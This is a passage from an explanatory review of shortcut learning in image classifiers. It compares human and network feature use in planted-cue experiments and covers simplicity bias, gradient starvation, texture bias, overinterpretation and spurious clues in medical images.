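| People, equal version: patch location, segment colour or patch size | 70% or more | high | high | 20–24% |
| People, unequal version: same features | high | high | high | 18–24% |
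| People, equal version: overall colour | 89% | medium | medium | medium |
| Network, equal version: all four features | high | at or below chance | above chance, except with overall colour | high |
| Network, unequal version: all four features | high | low | near chance in most experiments | high |

When the other feature was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people's results matched the pattern expected from relying on shape alone. Their accuracy in the Non-shape condition did not differ significantly from guessing, even in the unequal version, where shape was the less reliable feature.

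Overall colour was the exception. In the equal version, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. Hardly anyone used both, so the medium scores in the table are averages of two groups that behaved differently. In the unequal version, 7 people relied on shape and 18 on colour. The difference between versions might mean that some people respond to how well a feature predicts the category, but with 25 people in each version, it could easily be due to chance.

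The network learned something about shape in most of the equal versions but still favoured the non-shape feature. Predictive power can't explain this preference, since the two features predicted the category equally well, but it does seem to explain why the network almost stopped using shape in the unequal version.

Neither people nor the network tried one feature and then moved to another. In the tests during training, people's accuracy in the Shape condition closely followed their accuracy in the Both condition. The network's accuracy in the Non-shape condition closely followed its accuracy in the Both condition from the start. The ideal learner would have kept track of both features throughout.

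### When there is no shape to learn

People might have missed the other features only because shape was available and they had no need to look further. To check this, Malhotra and colleagues scattered the segments in every picture, which left only the non-shape feature. Ten people learned each task, this time with 500 training pictures:

| Only predictive feature | People's accuracy on new pictures |
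|---|---|
| Overall colour | 98.67% |
| Patch size | 52.40% |
| Segment colour | 21.47% |
| Patch location | 17.47% |

People learned overall colour quickly and patch size more slowly, but did no better than chance with the other two features. The network reached high accuracy with all four. A preference for shape can't fully explain the human result, because there was no consistent shape to prefer.

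In Experiment 6, the researchers told people in writing which kind of feature to look for and highlighted it in two example pictures. They also showed each picture for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus for good performance. Ten people tried each of the three harder features, with at least 300 training pictures. Accuracy was again above chance for patch size and at chance for segment colour and patch location. These results did not differ statistically from those of people who had received no hint.

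Malhotra and colleagues conclude that people must find the right kind of feature and also work out which value of it goes with which category, which can take a lot of memory. With segment colour, for example, one strategy is to remember all five colours in a picture, compare them with the colours in earlier pictures of the same category and rule out those that don't recur. This could exceed the capacity of visual short-term memory. Overall colour requires people to remember only one colour per picture. Similarly, people may learn one feature instead of two because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the extra effort.

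Networks don't have these limits. Malhotra and colleagues point out that convolutional networks can even learn to sort random noise into 1,000 arbitrary categories, with as many images as there are photographs in ImageNet, which is far beyond what people can do. In the preprint of the same work, they also suggest that people look for features that are more likely to generalise to new examples.

The explanation fits the order of difficulty well, but it remains an inference because the researchers did not measure people's memory or vary the number of segments, which would have tested it more directly. With ten people per group, the study could also have missed a small amount of learning, or one or two people who partly solved the task.

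### Which invariance counts as excessive

The participants can't serve as the oracle in these tasks, because the researchers decided which pictures belonged to which category. Judged by those labels, people were excessively invariant. The clearest evidence comes from the unequal versions, where a fifth of the training pictures had scattered segments, like the pictures in Non-shape. Replacing the telltale segment in such a picture with one from another category changes the correct label, but people's answers don't change to match, even though they had seen pictures of this kind in training.

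Conflict is different because the training labels do not determine which answer is correct. In the equal version, either shape or the non-shape feature alone is enough to classify every training picture correctly. In the unequal version, two rules still classify every training picture correctly. One always uses the non-shape feature, and the other uses shape when there is one and the non-shape feature otherwise. These rules give different answers in Conflict, where Malhotra and colleagues counted the shape's category as correct. If they had counted the other category, the network would have scored well and most people would have scored badly.

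As in the two-number example, whether ignoring a feature is a fault depends on who sets the correct label. Someone who ignores the colour of one part of a cup will still recognise cups of other colours. But if a factory used that colour to mark a faulty batch, the same person would miss every faulty cup. When researchers call a network excessively invariant because it ignores an object's shape, they usually assume that the label should match what people see.

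### Blocking and overshadowing

Animals can also fail to learn about a cue that predicts an outcome. The best-known example is blocking. As *Selectivity in associative learning* recounts, the psychologist Leon Kamin first taught rats that a burst of white noise came before an electric shock. He then presented the noise with a light, again followed by a shock. The rats learned little about the light, even though it also predicted the shock. Other researchers have since reported blocking in many kinds of learning, including people's judgments about causes.

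A standard explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which animals learn from the difference between what they expect and what happens. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = rate × (outcome − sum of V over all cues present).

Suppose a shock counts as 1 and the noise already has a strength of 1. When the light is added to the noise, the difference between the shock and their combined strength is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light's strength stays at zero. Gradient descent on squared error gives the same rule for a simple linear network. Networks that have learned a planted pixel learn little else, possibly because they too have little error left to reduce.

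The experiments with coloured patches are closer to overshadowing, which *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* distinguishes from blocking. In overshadowing, two cues appear together from the start, and the more noticeable one hinders learning about the other. But neither effect can explain why people failed when the non-shape feature was the only one available.

Researchers disagree about how reliably blocking occurs. Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022) replies in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* that their methods, including their choice of stimuli and control procedure, may have prevented it. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, a later study of adults navigating a virtual water maze, also found no blocking, possibly because its landmarks were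 all visual and too similar.

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) used a related design with both people and networks. Ninety-nine people watched moving dots and learned to choose a response by the direction of motion. Later, without announcement, the dots' colour also began to predict the correct response. Afterwards, 42.4% of participants said they had not noticed or used the colour. On the trials where motion was hardest to see, these people reached 68.7% accuracy late in the experiment, compared with 91.4% for those who reported using colour. They were still making many errors, so a lack of remaining error alone does not easily explain why they missed a useful cue.

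Some networks in the same study also failed to adopt the colour. Each had only two inputs, one for motion and one for colour, and an adjustable "gate" controlled how much each input affected the output. Training penalised open gates, and this penalty tended to shut out an input that had not yet been useful. With random noise added to the training steps, some networks suddenly began to use colour after a delay, while others never did. The networks that Malhotra and colleagues tested readily took up the more predictive feature, but evidently not every network trained by gradient descent does.

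### Lifelong experience, pretraining and newer models

The comparison may have been unfair, because people brought a lifetime of visual experience to a task that lasted a few hundred pictures, and shape is usually a good guide to what an object is. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) notes that the human preference for shape grows stronger with age and experience. Networks can also learn their preferences from data. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake found that small networks developed a preference for shape or colour depending on which defined their training categories.

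Malhotra and colleagues accept that people may acquire their preference for shape early in life, and that more training might lead some to switch, especially to patch size. To give a network comparable experience, they used a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet designed to encourage reliance on shape. It used shape more than the ordinary network did when both features were equally predictive. In the unequal versions, it still relied on the non-shape feature, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one on the new pictures. They argue that early experience might explain how people come to prefer shape, but that these networks don't explain why people keep that preference when another feature is more predictive in a new task.

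The frozen network is weaker evidence than it may seem. Freezing the layers preserves whatever they encode about shape, but they can also encode colour and size, and the last layer can use any of these. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that layers trained on data without a misleading cue made networks more robust, because the final layers then had to rely on the intended features. But their clean data came from the same task, whereas the shape-trained ResNet-50 had learned about entirely different objects.

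Other kinds of pretraining might work better. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports on networks trained with images that mimic how human vision develops. When an image combined the shape of one familiar object with the texture of another, the best version chose by shape 90% of the time, compared with 34% for a control network. This is close to the human level, but it does not show whether the preference would last through training on new categories that favour another feature.

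The networks also had more training, learning from 2,000 pictures many times over, while people saw 300. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) matched the conditions more closely. People and six pretrained networks, including a vision transformer and other recent designs, learned three categories of unfamiliar 3D objects from the same 36 images, shown six times. The seven people who clearly learned the task reached 75.35% accuracy on new images by the end. The older convolutional networks averaged 74.64% at their best, and the newer networks 83.13%. But the networks did better on the training images than on new ones, by between 4.8 and 25.6 percentage points on average during learning, while the gap for people was 0.2 points. The study suggests that people and networks learn differently even from the same images, but it can't show which features either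 group used, because it had no competing features like those in the patch pictures.

Malhotra and colleagues obtained the same pattern with VGG-16, AlexNet and a network trained from scratch, though all of these were convolutional. When they showed people the pictures for only a tenth of a second, at a controlled size and with 450 training pictures, accuracy in the Both condition fell to just under 60%, but people still relied on shape and remained at chance in the Non-shape condition.

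Nobody seems to have repeated the coloured-patch experiments with newer models. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) included vision transformers in tests with planted cues, but had no human participants. It found that higher learning rates, which mean larger training steps, increased reliance on the cue, while lower ones made networks more likely to learn the intended features. A high learning rate is unlikely to explain the patch results, because those experiments used a very low one, 0.00001.

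## Two objects in one image: networks that use only the simpler one

In the coloured-patch experiments, networks favoured the non-shape feature even when shape predicted the category just as well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference using pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, one above the other. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the trained networks used only the digit.

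### Shuffling one half at a time

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten-digit images. The researchers trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 of these joined pictures. They then shuffled one half across the test pictures, so that it was no longer related to the label, and left the other half in place. They report the results as AUC, which measures how well a network's scores separate the two classes, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning no better than guessing. The ranges below cover three versions of the dataset with different pairs of digits and objects.

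| Network | Nothing shuffled | Photographs shuffled | Digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |

This measures invariance to an informative feature quite directly. When the digits are shuffled, only the photograph still indicates the label, and the networks do no better than guessing. When the photographs are shuffled, about half the images contain the wrong vehicle, but the scores separate the classes just as well. The networks could have used the photographs, since a GoogLeNet trained on cars and trucks alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Shuffling also avoids a problem with removing a planted pixel, which leaves images unlike any in the training set. Shuffled images still contain ordinary digits and photographs, and only the combination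 can be new.

The AUC can stay at 1.00 even if the logits change, because two well-separated classes can move closer together without overlapping. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the logits, and found that their distribution was almost the same before and after they shuffled the photographs. Matching distributions don't prove that each picture kept the same logits, but they make a large effect of the photograph unlikely. They also mean that a network is about as confident when the two halves contradict each other as when they agree.

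### What "simple" means

Shah and colleagues call the tendency to learn simple rules "simplicity bias". They consider a feature simpler if a classifier using it alone needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary to reach the best possible accuracy. A number that is positive in one class and negative in the other needs one piece, a threshold at zero. In what they call a slab feature, the two classes alternate in bands along the number line, so five bands need four thresholds and seven need six.

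The definition applies exactly to artificial data made of such numbers. For the pictures, the researchers simply treat the digit as the counterpart of the one-threshold feature and the photograph as that of the slabs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that such constructed datasets are used because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They offer a definition for networks with a single hidden layer between the input and the output.

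In the artificial data, each input had 50 numbers. One separated the classes with a single threshold, and the other 49 did so with five bands each. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the single-threshold number. Shuffling the other 49 left the AUC at 1.00, while shuffling the single-threshold number reduced it to about 0.5. Using 249 five-band numbers instead of 49 made no difference. Networks trained without the single-threshold number learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy.

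The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In one dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature could give 100%. Six fully connected networks, each trained with the best of 180 combinations of settings, reached between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. The networks fitted more than 98% of the training examples, apparently by memorising the noisy ones instead of learning the bands. A shortcut usually doesn't reduce accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, but this one reduced it by about five percentage points.

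Starting from a network that already used the complex features helped somewhat. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-band features alone, mixed its weights with random ones in various proportions, and then trained the result on data that also had a simple feature. If at least half of the mixture was random, the network switched entirely to the simple feature. Even with no random weights, the network came to use the simple feature as well as the bands. Malhotra and colleagues saw similar but more complete forgetting when they added a pixel to photographs that a network could already classify.

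### How one feature can starve another

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on cross-entropy loss. At each training step, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. Once a quickly learned feature has made this probability small, the example hardly changes any weights, including those for other features that predict the label equally well. The researchers name excessive invariance as a possible consequence. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

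A logistic model, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy, shows this in numbers. It computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives the label "plus" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the training inputs are (5, 1), labelled plus, and (−5, −1), labelled minus. Both numbers predict the label perfectly, but the first has five times the scale. If q is the probability on the wrong label and the learning rate is 0.1, each step adds

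0.1 × 5 × q to w₁, and 0.1 × 1 × q to w₂.

Both weights start at zero, so q is 0.5, and the first step raises w₁ to 0.25 and w₂ to 0.05. The score for (5, 1) becomes 5 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.30, and q falls to 0.21. The second feature contributes only 0.05 of that score. Every later step is smaller. The last column shows how w₂ would grow if the second feature were the only one.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | q | w₂ if trained alone |
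|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.035 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 2.2 |

After 100 steps, w₂ is about a tenth of what it would have been without the first feature. If we flip the sign of the second number and present (5, −1), the model still answers plus with 99.4% probability. If we remove the first number and present (0, 1), the probability of plus is only 55%, compared with 90% for a model trained on the second feature alone. A larger input makes its own weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight in the score, so the first feature contributes 25 times as much as the second, however long training lasts.

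The model has not completely lost the second feature, since 55% is still above 50%. But with a little noise in the inputs, such a small weight would be of little use.

Pezeshki and colleagues work out the theory for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights. There each feature has a strength s and the trained network has a response z to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

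dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

so that making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's final response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, because under their definition two numbers that always match would count as a single feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also points out that they do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking in the course of training.

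Their demonstration uses two curved groups of points in a plane. When the groups interlocked slightly, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the groups just enough for a straight line to separate them, with a very narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the architecture and applying the usual kinds of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

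Shrinking gradients can't explain everything that Shah and colleagues found. Their own theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and a different loss, the hinge loss, under which an example keeps its full influence until its score passes a fixed threshold. In the proof, the network already classifies almost perfectly while every training example still has its full influence, yet the weights on a three-band feature have barely changed. This feature is +1 or −1 equally often in one class and always 0 in the other, so it averages zero in both classes and the changes to its weights nearly cancel out. A network can therefore fail to use a complex feature simply because the weights on that feature are slow to start changing. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, so it leaves open what longer training would do.

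### Predictivity and availability

In the logistic example, both features predict the label perfectly and differ only in scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generalize this distinction in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They define a feature's predictivity as how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability as how easily a network can extract it from the input. They object that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two.

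To vary predictiveness and availability separately, they generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that indicated the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally predictive. They spread each number over 100 input values along a random direction and multiplied it by a factor that set its availability. They measured bias as how much more a network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large but only 85% predictive, networks still relied on it more than the optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Making the core feature less available by passing it through additional nonlinear transformations had a similar effect.

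A ResNet-18 did the same with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, favouring the larger object even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller one's. In more natural pictures, of birds on land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If a is a feature's scale and μ is half the distance between its class averages, measured in standard deviations, the network depends more on the feature with the larger product

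a × μ.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. By this rule, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is about 24% larger than the other's. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

Under the same theory, linear networks have no bias towards availability, and linear models showed little in the experiments. The logistic example is also linear, but it strongly favours the larger feature because its classes are perfectly separate. When classes overlap, as in Hermann and colleagues' data, a logistic model's loss has a minimum, where a feature five times as large has a fifth of the weight. The loss in the example can always fall a little further, so it has no minimum and training never corrects the difference in scale.

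### Strong signals with little noise

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, asked what makes a visual feature easy. They drew three shapes, three textures and four colours, and trained ResNet-18 networks on classes that each combined two of these ten features. They then showed the networks pictures that combined features from different classes and recorded which class each network chose.

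Networks preferred the features that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences swapped too, and when all features were the same size, the networks had no general preference for shape, texture or colour. Preference for a colour fell steadily as the researchers varied its hue more within a class, made it more similar to the colour of another class, or left it out of more training pictures. They count all three changes as noise and summarise their results as signal minus noise. The formula doesn't weight its terms, so it can't be used to calculate how much noise outweighs a given number of pixels.

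Such weights would matter for the planted pixel, which has the smallest possible signal, yet networks still rely on it. Wolff and Wolff suggest that they do so because the pixel varies so little, while photographs and handwritten digits vary a great deal. They tested this by planting a pixel next to MNIST digits and training only on digits close to the average for their class. As the digits became more uniform, networks classified them more accurately without the pixel and eventually stopped using it. This is good evidence that a feature's variability affects whether a network learns it, so "signal" can't be the only thing that makes a feature available.

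They also re-examined a well-known test in which networks trained on ImageNet classify pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The same ResNet-50 chose by shape 21.4% of the time on the original pictures, 66.3% when the researchers blanked out the textured background, and 87.7% when they also halved the size of the object. So a network's measured preference for shape or texture depends partly on how much of each the pictures contain.

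### Where the explanations part ways

All four groups agree that networks don't use features in proportion to how well those features predict the label. But they would expect different results if someone enlarged the car or truck in Shah and colleagues' pictures. If simplicity is measured by the number of pieces in the boundary, there is no reason to expect a change, because enlarging an object need not reduce that number. Hermann and colleagues and Wolff and Wolff would both expect the network to use the vehicle more.

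Researchers also disagree about the cause. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the imbalance to training with cross-entropy, and Hermann and colleagues attribute it to nonlinear layers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks that attributes a preference for simple functions to the architecture alone, and treats ReLU units as critical to that preference. It proposes learning a new activation function for each dataset. However, Shah and colleagues found the same extreme preference with four standard activation functions, including tanh, which is quite unlike ReLU.

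Predictivity and availability can also be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut agreed more often with the correct label. The measure also missed a shortcut if the network learned another one sooner.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of training data to the picture. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some extra bits for every example that it predicts imperfectly:

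total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example.

Suppose going by colour takes 100 bits plus 0.2 per example, and going by shape takes 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per example. Colour needs fewer bits up to 6,000 examples, and shape needs fewer beyond that. A still more complicated rule, which memorises watermarks peculiar to the training data, might take 3,000 bits and nothing per example, so it would need the fewest bits beyond 40,000 examples. More data would first make the model more robust and then less so. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits with watermarks, and report that networks moved from one feature to the next in the predicted order.

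If two features predict the label equally well, they need the same number of extra bits per example, so the complex one would need more bits in total no matter how much data there was. This fits the networks that ignored the cars and trucks. The case with the noisy simple feature is harder to explain. The complex features were more predictive there, so the networks should switch to them given enough data, but they did not with 40,000 training examples.

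### Making networks use more than one feature

A possible remedy is to train several networks separately and combine their answers in an ensemble. Shah and colleagues found that this helps when the available features are equally simple, because each network learns a different few of them. Ensembles of five and ten networks raised accuracy from 75% by about 15% and 20%. When the data also contained one simple but noisy feature, every network learned that one and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% for ensembles of three, five and ten.

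Adversarial training did not help either. On data with ten simple and ten complex features, it led networks to combine several simple features but use none of the complex ones. When the perturbations became too large for the simple features to withstand, training failed and accuracy dropped to 50%.

An ensemble evidently needs some pressure on its members to differ. A diversity penalty provides this by adding a loss term that grows when the members respond alike. For the digit-and-photograph pictures, networks that use the photograph do seem to exist. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding them, although ordinary training does not lead to them.

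Pezeshki and colleagues change the loss of a single network. Their method, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits,

(λ/2) × (logit)²,

so that the network gains less from becoming extremely confident on the basis of one feature. They tested it on MNIST digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In training, the colour of a digit agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, but in the test only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a perfect classifier by shape would reach 75%.

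| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation needs training data from several sources in which the misleading feature varies, whereas spectral decoupling needs only one source. Spectral decoupling also works differently, because the network still learns the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, and the shape could outweigh them. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test data, which is impossible in a real application, and they present the result as evidence of control over what a network learns.

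The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. A method that used information about which attribute was misleading reached 87.78% on that group. This version of spectral decoupling had four settings to tune, two for each class.

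The penalty would not help in the logistic example, because it would limit both weights in the same proportion and leave the ratio of their contributions at 25 to 1. It can rebalance features only if those features differ across training examples.

Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than any of this. The new layer learns from data in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label, but it can use the neglected feature only to the extent that the inner layers have preserved it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 that had learned from planted pixels and recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

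## Object recognition trained on ordinary photographs and X-rays

Researchers planted the competing features in the experiments described so far, but ordinary photographs can also contain such features naturally. Texture is one candidate, since a cat's fur may identify it about as reliably as its outline does. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a modified ResNet-50 that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an object's outline. Its five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A classifier can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using overall shape, but this result doesn't show whether ordinary networks use it.

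### A cat with elephant skin

To find out, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. In the best-known example, a photograph of a cat is redrawn with the texture of elephant skin. These "cue-conflict" images resemble those in the Conflict condition of the coloured-patch experiments, but the networks tested on them had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

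The researchers made 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly when shown separately. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer, and didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions.

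| | Chose by shape | Chose by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out all answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for people and networks alike.

ResNet-50 gave the original photograph of the cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. It gave the version with elephant skin 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, leaving almost nothing for any breed of cat. If people's answers determine the correct label, this is excessive invariance, because the network classifies both a close-up of elephant skin and the cat with elephant skin as elephants, even though their correct labels differ.

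### Rearranged silhouettes

Also in 2018, Baker, Lu and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object (*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*). The network's first choice matched the shape for five of them and the texture for four, so it usually recognised neither. It gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 silhouettes, and the reverse for 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

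The split is much more even than in the cue-conflict test. One possible reason is that the texture here covered only the object, whereas style transfer also covers the background. That would fit Wolff and Wolff's finding that ResNet-50 chose by shape far more often after they blanked out the textured background.

Baker and colleagues then took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 could classify, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged their parts. This destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. The network still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. For the sixth, a shirt, its top five included "sweatshirt". Ten students saw each scrambled silhouette for one second and correctly named 28% of them, based on the per-object results (the figure in the paper's text is 23.33%). They correctly named about 97% of intact silhouettes.

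According to the paper's abstract, networks gave scrambled shapes the same labels as ordinary ones. This slightly overstates the results, because the correct label was on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones. The sample is also very small, with six pictures and one network. Under Tramèr and colleagues' stricter definition, a scrambled camel isn't an example of excessive invariance, because it doesn't show any other object. The students pointed out that the scrambled figures weren't real examples of their labels.

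In the reverse test, the researchers gave the same six silhouettes jagged edges, which left the overall shape intact. The network's top five labels no longer included the correct one for any silhouette, but people still recognised 91.67% of the objects after one second. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network uses local pieces of shape, such as the curve of a handle, but not the way the pieces fit together.

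### Five per cent of the pixels

Both tests used artificial images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept real photographs and hid most of each one. They looked for a "sufficient input subset", a minimal set S of pixels for which

f(x with everything outside S masked) ≥ τ,

where f is the probability that the network gives to its predicted class and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. To find such a set, the algorithm masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, then repeats the step with the pixels that remain. ImageNet pictures have too many pixels for this, so there the researchers used gradients to choose many pixels at once.

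On CIFAR-10, the average subset at the 99% threshold contained less than 5% of the image. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every test image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and measured the accuracy of networks that had been trained on full images:

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% |
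| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% |

The networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full images. Four people who classified 100 images from only the selected 5% of pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see the full images and 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues suspect that colours helped a little, since a patch of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

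On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average 9.14% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the image's borders, outside the object. For a pizza they showed the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. The researchers describe these subsets of pixels as visually nonsensical, but they ran no human test on ImageNet. Some subsets contain recognisable things, such as bamboo, which is a reasonable clue to a panda.

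Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing relevant. Still, a network that can classify an image from 5% of its pixels may use the other 95% when they are available, just as someone who can recognise a cat from its head alone might also recognise it from its tail.

The selected pixels also depend heavily on the network. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on them. To check whether the algorithm had merely found quirks of a single network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These networks reached between 92.5% and 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, so the researchers argue that the pixels contain real information about the class.

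A weakness of this argument is that the first network chose the pixels using the whole image, so the positions of the visible pixels may themselves reveal the class to a new network. Random selection avoids this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached 50–54% accuracy. A few scattered pixels are therefore quite informative, but perhaps less so than the higher figures suggest.

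Hiding a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing made the networks depend on larger subsets of the pixels. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on normal CIFAR-10 images but rose by 5.3 to 6.3 points on images with noise, blur and other corruptions.

### Rulers and hospitals

Medical images can contain accidental clues that work much like a planted pixel. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that did well on benchmark data but relied on rulers in the pictures. Rulers appeared when dermatologists already suspected cancer, so their presence predicted the label.

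The hospital where a chest X-ray was taken can be a clue to whether the patient has pneumonia, because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second, and a mark on every scan shows where it was taken. A classifier that uses only the mark and ignores the lungs would reach an AUC of 0.78 on the combined scans. Its AUC within either hospital would be 0.5, no better than guessing. A test on new scans from the same mix of the two hospitals would not reveal the problem, but a test at a third hospital probably would.

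In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks trained for a simulated pneumonia screening task worked at other sites, and found that performance varied. A drop in performance at a new hospital does not by itself show which clue a network used, since patients, equipment and diagnostic habits can also differ.

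### Preferring one cue and ignoring the other

A network can use shape even if it chooses texture whenever the two suggest different categories. Suppose a network adds 2 points to a category's score when the shape fits and 3 points when the texture fits. It would choose texture in every such conflict, as would a network that adds 3 points for texture and none for shape.

| Picture | Network that uses both | Network that ignores shape |
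|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat, 5 to 0 | cat, 3 to 0 |
| Cat's outline with elephant skin | elephant, 3 to 2 | elephant, 3 to 0 |
| Cat's outline without any texture | cat, 2 to 0 | undecided, 0 to 0 |

Both networks would get a shape score of 0% in a cue-conflict test, but only the second is invariant to shape. The first decides by texture in the second row, yet its scores for "cat" still reflect the outline. To distinguish the two networks, we have to remove the texture or look at the scores before the final decision. The digit-and-photograph pictures were strong evidence of invariance because shuffling the photographs left even the distribution of logits almost unchanged.

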